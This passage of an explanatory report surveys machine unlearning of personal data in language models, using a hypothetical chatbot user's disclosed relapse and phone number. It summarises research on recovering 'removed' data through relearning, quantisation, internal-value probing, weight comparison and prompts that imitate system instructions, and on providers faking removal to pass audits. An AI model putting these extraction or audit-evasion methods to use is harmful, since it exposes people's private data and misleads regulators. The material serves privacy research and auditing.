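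The model was trained on each detail 120 times, using four rewordings over 30 epochs, far more than Mara's single mention. The method also needs a short list of candidates, which exists for a phone number but not for a story. An attacker might adapt the blood-type version, which scores eight complete answers and picks the least likely. Someone who suspected a relapse, a debt or an affair could compare those three in the same way, but would have to allow for some answers being less likely whoever the person is.

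### Training the model a little more

A *relearning attack* briefly trains an unlearned model on text related to what it lost. If that text contains the answer, a correct response afterward doesn't show that the information survived unlearning, because the model may have learned it again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by using facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to all the facts, then trained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest.

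They define removal in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

Nobody could tell from the weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The attack can show that information remains in the model, but it cannot show that the information is gone.

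They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They compared each unlearned model's accuracy after the attack with the original model's after the same training. For facts learned in pre-training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy. These models had lost at most 5% of their other knowledge during unlearning.

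Multiple-choice tests can overstate how much unlearned information a model recovers. The LessWrong forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined answers that fine-tuning had restored on a test of hazardous knowledge. Only 40–47% appeared genuine, while the others contradicted themselves or became nonsense.

The result was different for random birth years, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the attack recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% after the same training, and guessing would give 25%. These two methods therefore left little for the attack to recover, although the recovery rate for RMU was still high. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse, but they tried only one such dataset.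 If they are right, a disclosure that entered through fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one from pre-training.

Results on real emails are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on personal details from the Enron archive, applied unlearning, then fine-tuned it again on 50 examples. The table gives the share of details that the model produced.

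| Model | Asked directly | After brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Retrained without the details | 0.02% | 13.1% |

The retrained model's 13.1% presumably comes from details that are easy to guess, such as email addresses built from names. The original model scored about 47 percentage points higher, and gradient ascent removed only six of those points. The internal values help explain why. After NPO, they stayed more than 98% similar to the original model's until the 24th of 28 layers. NPO mostly changed the last few layers, so brief fine-tuning may have needed to repair only those.

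The two studies got different results for RMU, which resisted the attack on the Enron details but not the one on birth years. One reason may be how much damage each team accepted. In the Enron experiment, RMU cut the model's score on questions about retained news articles from 27.4 to 8.4, and a badly damaged model may be harder to repair. The birth-year result comes from models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. But damage probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that this accuracy fell to 25%, their attack still left the model able to do well on questions about the years of historical events.

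The Enron addresses may also have been easier to recover than a birth year or a phone number would be, because a person's name provides most of their email address.

Relearning may not require an attacker. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied models that classify images. After unlearning, accuracy on the removed images was about 50%. Further training on only the retained images raised it to nearly 100%, while a model retrained without the removed images stayed at 50%. Language models may behave differently. But developers fine-tune them repeatedly, so if the same thing happened to the sobriety app's model, a routine update could bring Mara's number back.

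### Rounding the weights

Developers often *quantise* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. They removed news articles and Harry Potter books with methods that also protect the rest of the model. The edited models kept an average of 21% of the material at full precision and 83% when stored with 4 bits per weight.

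Gradient ascent with KL regularisation cut the overlap between the model's output and the original Harry Potter text to 13 out of 100. At 4-bit precision, the overlap rose to 76, compared with 85 for the original model at 4 bits and 14 for a retrained model.

Quantisation rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

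where $N$ is the number of bits. Suppose that the largest weight is 1 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.300 to 0.304. With 4 bits, the step is 0.125 and both values round to 0.25, so the edit disappears. With 8 bits, the step is about 0.008 and the two values round to different numbers. This explains why 8-bit versions behaved much like the full-precision models.

Hu and colleagues tried the same thing on their invented people and recovered very little. Storing the models with 4 bits never lowered the error on years of birth or insurance numbers by more than 0.03. It also weakened their own attack. After gradient ascent with KL, the error of the least likely digits rose from 0.11 at full precision to 0.80 with 4 bits. They conclude that findings about general knowledge don't necessarily apply to private details.

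The size of the edits may explain the difference better than the type of information does. Unlearning on news and books commonly uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, to protect the rest of the model. Hu and colleagues used rates between 0.0002 and 0.001, which should move the weights much further, making rounding less likely to undo the changes.

A remedy that Zhang and colleagues tested supports this. They raised the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and edited only the parts of the model most involved with the unwanted text. After NPO with a retain term, this reduced the overlap with Harry Potter in the 4-bit model from 66 to zero. The higher learning rate sometimes damaged the model, and in one case its score on a trivia test fell from 6.7 to zero.

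The comparison of learning rates is rough, because Hu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, for which developers normally use higher rates. Removing the same postcodes at both rates would show which explanation is right. Until then, a provider that removes Mara's number at a low learning rate to protect the model should also test the compressed version it plans to release.

### Reading the internal values

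An attacker or auditor can also look at the values a model computes between its input and its output. Goel and colleagues trained classifiers on these values to measure how much information about which texts were in the forget set survived unlearning. The classifiers could still identify those texts.

The researchers trained one classifier on the original model's internal values and another on the edited model's to predict whether a text was in the forget set, and required the two to agree. The better the pair predicted membership, the more information about it the two models shared, which the researchers call *residual knowledge*. This is at most one bit, because membership is a yes-or-no question. For Llama 3 on TOFU's author profiles, it was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO, 0.08 after RMU and 0.002 after retraining.

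Residual knowledge also helped predict which models were vulnerable. Across the Llama models, its correlation with the success of fine-tuning attacks was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a standard membership test. An auditor could use it as a warning sign without running every attack. But it shows only that a text was in the forget set, whereas other methods can recover content. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Patil, Hase and Bansal that extracted deleted facts from a model's internal values.

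Goel and colleagues also used their classifiers as a defence. The system declines to answer when both classifiers predict with high confidence that a question concerns removed material. This raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered general ability only from 0.51 to 0.49. However, one classifier takes the original model's internal values as input, so the provider would have to keep running that model, which still contains Mara's disclosure.

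### What a removal can reveal

In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), Wu and colleagues extracted removed texts by comparing a model before and after retraining. The paper describes attackers who can download both versions of an open model, or who may have saved token scores from earlier queries to a closed one. Suppose the old model gave "3" a probability of 0.20 and "7" 0.15 for the next digit of Mara's number, and the new model gives them 0.20 and 0.08. Neither model ranks "7" first, but its probability fell, which suggests that it is the correct digit.

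The edited weights alone may reveal whose data a provider removed. In a student project at Stanford, Mou tested whether an attacker could pick out the unlearned examples from a list of candidates. The best attack using the weights was up to 99% accurate, even with thousands of candidates, while attacks without the weights barely beat guessing. Being identified this way could in itself harm Mara, because a removal request to a sobriety app suggests that she used one.

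Removing one person's data can also affect other people's privacy. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that taking some people's details out of the training data can cause a model to memorise other people's. Adding personal details also increased memorisation of other people's, by up to about 7.5 times. If the sobriety app retrained its model without Mara's chat, it would need to test again for everyone else's details, because the new model might reveal a number that the old one never did.

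Some editing methods increase leaks. Chen and colleagues tried to overwrite the link between names and details by training the model on names paired with other people's details. The model answered 14.5% of direct questions correctly before this training and up to 40.7% afterward, perhaps because the training had reinforced its tendency to answer such questions with real details.

### How much access does an attacker need?

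Someone who only uses ChatGPT or Claude can't carry out most of these attacks. Rounding the weights and reading internal values require access to the weights. Picking the least likely digit requires token scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their recent models. An interface that gives the 20 most probable tokens would normally leave out the least likely digit, but an attacker could identify it if the other nine digits were all listed.

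Relearning requires less access to the model. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the fine-tuning services that companies sell to developers, without having the weights. The provider could screen the uploaded examples, but those needn't mention Mara.

Prompts alone can also recover information after some unlearning methods. In the Enron experiment, adding a few examples to the prompt raised recovery after DPO from zero to 31%, compared with 5% for the retrained model. Recovery after gradient ascent or NPO stayed below 1%. Gupta and colleagues attacked edited models with reworded questions. Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions counted as successful 82.5–90% of the time, and multiple-choice prompts 45–70%. Those rates include lucky guesses, so they are weaker evidence than the Enron comparison.

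A closed model therefore protects Mara from most outsiders, but not from the provider's staff, someone who steals the weights, or a later decision to release them.

No attack can recover a number that the weights never contained. If Mara's chat appeared only once in the pre-training data, the model probably never memorised her number. Training it on hints about her would produce only guesses, unless an unnecessary attempt at unlearning had made the model rank the correct digits as least likely. Her relapse is easier to infer from hints, even for a model that never saw her chat.

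### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

*Distillation* trains one model to reproduce another model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it can make unlearning much harder to reverse.

Researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to make it forget Korean. As a best case for unlearning, they trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had only seen English, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean text, the model that had seen Korean before relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, since its weights had never held any.

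The researchers then replaced the English-only model with models edited by practical unlearning methods. Distilling these into new student models also slowed relearning, sometimes to nearly the rate of a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the edited model was a poor teacher. In an arithmetic version, where the goal was to forget multiplication and division, RMU left the model only 62% accurate on the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep, and its student was less resistant to relearning than the others.

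Training a student from scratch costs about as much as retraining. To reduce the cost, the researchers start from a damaged copy of the edited model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the edited model it replaces. They then distil the edited model into this copy until it recovers. A larger $\alpha$ removes more of what the old weights held but requires more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering means checking all of it.

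For a model like Llama 3, 60–80% would mean processing the equivalent of 9 to 12 trillion tokens, which no provider would do for Mara alone. But companies already distil large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. If a provider applied unlearning to the large model first, the small one could gain this protection for little extra cost. The large model would still contain whatever the unlearning had failed to remove.

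Lee and colleagues removed whole skills that had made up as much as half of the training data, not one person's details. They tested for relearning but not for the low-ranked digits that revealed the insurance numbers. In distillation, a student model copies its teacher's probabilities on the texts used. If Mara's chat were among those texts, the student might also learn to give the digits of her number unusually low probabilities. To prevent that, the provider would have to find every copy of her chat and leave it out of the distillation texts.

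## Can anyone verify that a disclosure has been removed?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a removal worked. If a provider says it has removed Mara's disclosure from its model, she might want better evidence, but on her own she can only question the chatbot, like any other user. An auditor invited by the provider might get the weights from before and after the edit, and a regulator can also demand records and question staff. Any of them might catch a careless removal, but none can establish from the model alone that the chat no longer influences it.

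### Why the weights can't prove it

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) starts from the common definition that a model has unlearned Mara's chat if training without the chat could have produced the same weights.

They then look at how training moves the weights. At each step, the program averages the gradients of all the texts in a batch, and only the average affects the weights, so different batches can produce almost the same step. This becomes more likely as batches grow. If a batch holds $b$ randomly chosen examples whose gradients have a total variance of $\sigma^2$, the chance that the batch's average lies at least $\varepsilon$ from the overall mean is at most

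$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two batches within $\varepsilon$ of the mean are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so one can replace the other.

Suppose the provider kept a log of the batches it used and the weights after each step. An auditor can check the log by rerunning steps, but has to tolerate small differences because computer chips round numbers differently. The provider finds the step that used Mara's chat, searches for a batch without it that gives nearly the same result, and writes that batch into the log instead. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. The log now describes a training run that never used her chat but ends in the same weights the provider already had.

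The same weights would then count as both having and not having unlearned the chat. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the weights nor a log can prove unlearning. A provider can credibly claim only that it followed a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can audit that procedure.

They tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. By trying random batches of 1,000 images, they reproduced single training steps with an error of about one millionth. Even when they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth. They did not test language models, and they acknowledge that a stricter check might catch their forgeries.

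Forging is easiest when an example has little effect on the average, which is also when the model probably retained little of it. If a model had memorised Mara's number after dozens of repetitions, the provider would have to forge each of those training steps. Each substitute batch would need to train the model to produce the same ten digits after the same words, without containing them. That looks much harder, although her chat would still supply only a small part of each average, and a loose tolerance might hide the difference. The argument is therefore weaker for a number that someone could extract than for a faint trace, and strongest against Mara's other possible complaint, that the company used her words at all.

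Stricter definitions compare probability distributions over models, but that doesn't help an auditor, who has one model and can't tell which distribution it came from. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions based on retraining as generally not auditable. It instead uses a criterion of statistical independence that an auditor can test on outputs without a retrained model for comparison. A model that meets the criterion and stays useful is provably close to a retrained one. But an auditor who relies on outputs has to trust whoever supplies them.

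### What membership inference can tell a judge

An auditor could instead ask whether the model behaves as though it had trained on Mara's chat. To persuade a judge, the auditor would need the test's false-positive rate, meaning how often it accuses a model that never trained on the chat. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, write it as

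$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[T(f, x) \in S\big],$$

where $x$ is the chat, $T$ is the test's score (such as the model's loss on the chat) and $S$ is the range of scores that counts as evidence of training. The probability is over models trained without the chat, and the auditor has none. An outsider doesn't know what else was in the training data, and training even one such model would cost about as much as the original.

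A common shortcut is to measure the test's error rate on texts written after training ended, which the model can't have seen. These may differ from older texts in topic and style, so the error rate may not be the same for both. A model can also give one text an unusual loss by chance. Suppose half of all models trained without Mara's chat would still give it a low loss, but all of them would give other unseen chats a high loss. The test would wrongly flag Mara's chat as training data half the time, even though its measured error rate on the other chats would be zero.

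Some researchers have compared a published text with drafts that its author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write, so a model can learn about it without training on it. Similarly, if a model trains on a chat in which Mara's sister describes the relapse, it may assign a high probability to Mara's own message without having trained on it.

When a provider honours most removal requests, even a test with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests and ignores 100 of them. A test that catches 10% of the ignored requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 10 ignored requests and 99 honoured ones, so about nine in ten accusations would be false. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore recommend judging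 such tests by how much they detect at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard, and their own test, LiRA, was ten times as powerful.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an auditor who uses a membership inference test in court to show that a company trained on sensitive data. These tests often flag examples that only resemble the training data, so the company can discredit the auditor by showing that the test also flags similar examples it never trained on. A test might show that a model had trained on confessions of relapse, but not that Mara's was among them.

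Proving removal depends on a different error rate, which is how often the test misses a chat that the model did train on. If a test catches only 10% of such chats, a clean result is almost no evidence of removal. Goel and colleagues point to evidence that these tests sometimes do little better than guessing on language models.

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence that a model trained on a text. One is a canary chosen at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible secrets. If the test accuses the provider whenever the model ranks the canary among its top $k$ candidates, then

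$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

This holds without any retraining, because only $k$ candidates can occupy the top $k$ places in any model's ranking. If Mara had typed a random nine-digit code into her chat, a model that had never seen it would have a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking it first. A code mentioned only once would seldom rank that high, even in a model trained on the chat. The codes that appeared once in Schwarzschild and colleagues' fine-tuning data typically ranked only in the top 6% of candidates, and a code the model had never seen would land there 6% of the time.

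The ranking also requires token probabilities, which Mara can't get from the newest commercial chatbots. If a canary ranks low after an edit, that shows only that the model no longer gives the code an unusually high probability, since the provider could have targeted the code itself.

Extraction is also acceptable evidence, because a chatbot would be very unlikely to reproduce several sentences of Mara's message word for word by coincidence.

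### When the provider controls the answers

Even a good test of a model's answers is unreliable if the provider doesn't let the auditor see the real ones. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) devised two ways to fake removal in models that classify images. To fake removing a whole category, such as every photo of one person, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal values into an answer, so that the model gave confused answers about that category. To fake removing individual photos, they left the weights unchanged. The system kept a list of the photos, and when an auditor submitted one, it returned the model's scores for an unseen photo of the same kind.

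The researchers ran three tests on the outputs: accuracy on the removed photos, LiRA, and a comparison of the model's answers before and after the supposed removal. Fake removals passed 97.0% of the time for whole categories and 97.7% of the time for individual photos.

Faking the removal of individual photos is much like adding Mara's number to an output filter. The image system recognised only exact photos, so an auditor might have detected the deception by altering them slightly. To fake removal, a chatbot provider would have to anticipate every way of asking about Mara. That is easier when the questions are fixed, as Thaker and colleagues showed with a name filter that blocked nearly every question about TOFU's removed authors.

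Zhou and colleagues propose checking the model's internal values instead. For each photo, their method compares the original and edited models on four things:

- which internal units respond most strongly;
- how far the internal values have moved;
- whether the photo has the same nearest neighbours in a reference collection;
- whether the photo still sits close to others of its kind.

The test takes the same measurements on an equal number of photos that should have stayed, because any further training shifts a model's internal values somewhat. It then shuffles the labels "removed" and "kept" many times to estimate how large a gap between the two groups arises by chance. The model passes only if at least two of the four measurements show a clear gap.

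The method accepted 98.9% of genuine category removals and 94.9% of genuine removals of individual photos, and rejected more than 99% of fake removals. All the models were image classifiers, including several convolutional networks and a transformer, the type of network that language models use. The researchers left models that generate text or images for later work.

Several things would make the method less reliable for Mara. When the provider removed only three-quarters of the requested photos, the method still accepted the result 65% of the time for individual photos and 84% for categories, so a provider that missed some copies of her chat might pass. The main requests for individual photos covered a tenth of the training data, and one chat would leave a far fainter signal. The auditor also needs the original model, which still contains whatever the provider promised to remove. The researchers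 assume the auditor sees the model's true internal values, and they leave open how to confirm that the audited model is the one the public uses.

The method also measures change in the model, which doesn't show that the information is gone. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal values, might easily pass a version of this check, although Deeb and Roger recovered much of the information it appeared to have removed.

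Goel and colleagues' classifiers do work on language models, but they give only a lower bound on residual knowledge. A high value shows that something about the removed texts remains, while a low value may mean that the classifiers missed it. Hu and colleagues argue that auditors need the model's weights to assess removal at all. They consider their own recovery method far from the best possible, so failing to recover a disclosure with it is weak evidence that the disclosure is gone.

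### Checking the procedure instead

If evidence has to come from the removal procedure, the provider can open its records to an auditor, train on hardware that certifies what it ran, or supply a mathematical proof. Each of these is stronger evidence of removal if the provider retrained the model without Mara's chat than if it edited the existing model. Even a perfect record of an edit with NPO would establish only that the provider ran it, and NPO can leave information behind. The record would be stronger evidence if the provider had used certified removal, which offers a mathematical guarantee about the result.

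An auditor of records would compare deletion requests with the list of training texts, search for Mara's number and distinctive phrases, and rerun a sample of training steps. This could expose honest mistakes, such as an old backup accidentally included in a new training run. Such mistakes are probably more common than forged logs.

The auditor may not need to read anyone's chats. The provider can compute a hash of each text, a short code that changes completely if a single character changes, and publish a summary of the full list of hashes that it can't alter later. If the list is sorted, the provider can prove that a text is absent by showing the two neighbouring hashes that its hash would fall between.

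This works poorly for chats because providers alter them before training. A hash of Mara's original message wouldn't match a version that OpenAI's Privacy Filter had stripped of her name and number. The proof that her original message is absent would be valid, but the story of her relapse could still be in the data. Splitting a chat into turn-by-turn examples would cause the same problem.

*Secure hardware* runs a program in a protected part of a chip, which then signs a statement identifying the program, the hash of its input data, and its output. The same kind of chip can certify which model is answering the public, filling the gap that Zhou and colleagues leave open. A *cryptographic proof of training* shows mathematically that running a stated program on the listed data produces the model's weights. A regulator could check the proof without seeing the data or rerunning the training.

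| Evidence | What it would show | Whom or what Mara has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of training records | The records contain no copy that the auditor recognised | The auditor, and the provider's honesty about its records | Staff time and storage; one saved copy of a model with 400 billion weights takes about 800 gigabytes |
| Secure hardware | A stated program produced these weights from data with a stated hash | The chip's maker and its security | Some loss of speed, and the provider must use it from the start of training |
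| Cryptographic proof | The same, without relying on a chip | The mathematics and the software | Far more computation than the training itself, which has so far confined such proofs to small models |

Thudi and colleagues consider verified computation promising but incomplete. A provider could use Mara's chat to search for substitute texts that have the same effect, then run a verified training step on those. To prevent that, an auditor would also need to control where the data came from, which Thudi and colleagues leave to future work. They expect checking to be too expensive for ordinary users, so a regulator might have to do it for them.

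Zhou and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence usually requires the provider to plan for it before training or keep detailed records. There is no public sign that any chatbot company offers its users such evidence. If Mara's provider trained without these arrangements, it can't add them afterwards and could at most offer a verified retraining.

### Are the weights personal data?

Article 17 of the GDPR lets Mara demand erasure if, for instance, she withdraws the consent the company relied on or the company no longer needs her data. The company normally has a month to respond, and it must be able to show that it complies with the law. The right covers only personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the company does not have to change a model's weights if they contain none.

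In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took that position in a discussion paper. A language model breaks text into tokens and stores statistical relationships between them. In the authority's view, these relationships don't refer to any particular person, even if the model sometimes outputs a true fact about someone. Under this reading, Mara could demand that the company erase her stored chat and stop the chatbot from revealing her secret, but not that it change the model. An output filter might fully satisfy her request.

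The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took a different view that December. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data about the people in its training set or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

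This standard is easier to meet than mathematical proof, because the likelihood has to be insignificant, not zero. A provider could offer relevant evidence by trying thousands of times to extract each chat in a large sample. The EDPB also lists measures that companies can document, such as limiting the personal data they collect and testing models against known attacks.

A regulator can't yet fully apply the test, because researchers keep finding new means that people are reasonably likely to use. Anyone with the weights can easily pick the least likely digit, but an audit that used only ordinary questions would have missed this method. A finding that a model is anonymous therefore holds only as long as nobody finds a better attack.

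Removal is also harder to verify when more people's data is involved. Suppose each chat has a one-in-a-million chance of being recoverable. If a company trains on a billion chats, about a thousand would be recoverable on average. Mara's own risk would be tiny, but the company would struggle to show that the model held nobody's personal data.

Retraining a model is also different from meeting the two legal conditions. A regulator can accept that a model is anonymous only if its outputs don't relate to the people whose data trained it. Yet a retrained model could still infer Mara's relapse from her sister's description. The EDPB notes that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. A company could therefore retrain without Mara's chat and still have a chatbot that produces her relapse, while another company could prevent this with only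 a good filter.

The opinion gives companies a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. If a company trains a model unlawfully but then demonstrates that it is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier violation shouldn't affect it. If the model still holds personal data, a regulator may have to ask whether the company can lawfully use it. So whether the company can keep using the model may depend on evidence that mostly comes from the company itself.

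Mara's relapse is also health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The opinion doesn't analyse these rules, but it cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's highest court. Under that judgment, if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate out the sensitive items during collection, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. A large collection of chats almost certainly includes something about someone's health.

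### Changes to EU law

The EU is now rewriting some of these rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position. The position keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In February, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had opposed changing that definition, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. If the definition survives, the dispute about weights will remain a matter of interpretation.

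The Council would also write into the GDPR that companies may develop and run AI models on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that many providers already rely on this ground, although lawyers dispute it. The Austrian privacy group noyb says in its statement *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI". None of this is law yet. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin.

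The treatment of sensitive data could matter more to Mara. A Council of the EU paper describes the European Commission's proposed exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI development unintentionally. Under the Commission's text, a company that finds such data in a model must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company must instead keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from other people. In those cases, suppression would be a lawful substitute for removal, and the legal question would be about outputs, where Zhou and colleagues found deception easiest.

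Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that an earlier Council draft excluded data collected through prompts from this exception. If the final law does the same, a company would need another legal ground, such as Mara's explicit consent, to train on what she told its chatbot.

### Orders that avoid the question

California has partly answered whether a model can hold personal information. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to cover personal information in AI systems that can output it. Because coverage depends on what a system can output, it is debatable whether a filter is enough. The act's deletion right also covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, so Mara couldn't use it to get her sister's chat deleted.

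Copyright courts have considered whether models contain copies of their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the pictures used in training. Anyone can compare a chatbot's output with a published song, but Mara would have to produce her confession in court to show that a chatbot had repeated it.

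US regulators have sometimes avoided the need to verify removal by ordering companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which made a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with its users' photos. In 2022 it imposed a similar order on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from a weight-loss app for children. Nobody has to show what the weights retain under such orders, because the FTC objects to how the company obtained the data. The South Korean court that ruled against Scatter Lab also did not need to examine the company's model.

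Even these orders depend on trust, since a company can keep a hidden copy of a deleted model. The FTC therefore makes the company confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, so that lying about it is a crime. A regulator could demand the same from a provider that claims to have removed Mara's chat. But an executive could honestly swear that the company had run its unlearning method and still not know whether the method had worked.

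## Can models be trained so that less has to be removed?

If training had left little of Mara's disclosure in the weights, her provider would have less to remove and less to prove. This depends on what the provider does before she asks for removal. It can strip sensitive details from the chats before training, limit how much any one text changes the weights, or build the model so that one person's contribution can be removed as a unit.

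### Filtering and redaction

The easiest safeguard is to delete identifying details before training, as OpenAI does with Privacy Filter. Older detectors rely on patterns, so they treat ten digits in a familiar grouping as a phone number, especially near a word like "call". Newer ones are small neural networks that give each token a probability of belonging to a category such as "phone number". The provider then blanks out runs of neighbouring tokens that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more phone numbers, but also removes more order codes by mistake. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, ease this trade-off with a second classifier that predicts whether the text contains a phone number at all.

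Detectors' miss rates depend heavily on the type of detail. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on 1,773 hand-labelled documents. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, caught 97% of the documents containing a US Social Security number. Google's detector caught 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's commercial Azure service 70%.

Names are harder to detect. In the criminal cases examined in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of cases and Privacy Filter in 66.6%. A tool built on GPT-5.4, a much larger model, missed at least one in 22.8%. The researchers were comparing these tools with their own. A case can mention many people, so these rates don't mean that the tools miss most names. Even a detector that catches 95% of names would miss at least one in 64% of texts that contain twenty. According to *A Critical Appraisal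 and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), 95% is roughly the practical benchmark for medical notes. At that rate, about one in ten messages like Mara's, with one name and one phone number, would still contain at least one of them.

Published scores also depend on what the test's makers count as an identifier. One public benchmark treats the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. When Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the benchmark, the model rejected between 59% and 86% of the examples in five categories. In real chats, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found 201 messages in which a tutoring service's redaction had missed personal details, 159 of them names. Of the items the service had flagged as phone numbers, 93% weren't personal.

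If the detector works perfectly on Mara's message, the provider trains on something like "I'm [NAME]. After four years sober I've relapsed, and my sister doesn't know. My number is [PHONE]." Her sister would probably recognise Mara if she read this in a leaked file. Learning Mara's story from the model would be harder, because the model has no name to attach it to. If the sister described the situation and the model continued with a relapse, she couldn't tell whose relapse it was. Redaction therefore protects Mara's story better in the model's weights than in the stored data.

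Deleting the story too would require agreement on what counts as private. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues asked 85 people to redact documents for *RedactionBench* (2026). Their choices matched the benchmark's labels 89.4% of the time for details that are sensitive in any context, such as passwords, but only 47.7% for details whose sensitivity depends on context, which surely include "four years sober". In *REDACT* (2026), a test in 25 languages, rule-based detectors did worst on highly sensitive details and on details that people had not stated word for word.

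If the filter catches every occurrence of a number before training, the model is equivalent to one retrained without that number, and nobody can extract the number from the weights. The filter doesn't remove the relapse in any of the four senses, and it doesn't delete the original chat from storage.

### Deduplication

Models memorise repeated text more strongly, so developers commonly remove duplicates from training data. A program compares documents, or long runs of tokens within them, and keeps one copy of each match. This helps when thousands of web pages repeat someone's address. Mara typed her message once, so there is usually no duplicate to remove.

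The exception is repetition that the provider creates. If the provider makes a separate training example for each turn of her conversation, her opening message might appear in ten examples. A program that matches passages could cut the ten copies to one, but a program that compares whole examples might keep all ten because each ends differently. Neither program prevents a fine-tuning run from passing over the same data ten times.

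Even for copied text, deduplication makes extraction less likely but doesn't guarantee removal in any of its four meanings. More (2025), in *Privacy in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that attackers who combine several prompts and several versions of a model can extract up to twice as much as earlier tests suggested, even from deduplicated data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of each training text on the model, so it also covers private information that a filter fails to detect.

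Let $D$ be the training data and $D'$ the same data with some other text in place of Mara's chat. A training procedure $T$ is *$(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private* if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible models,

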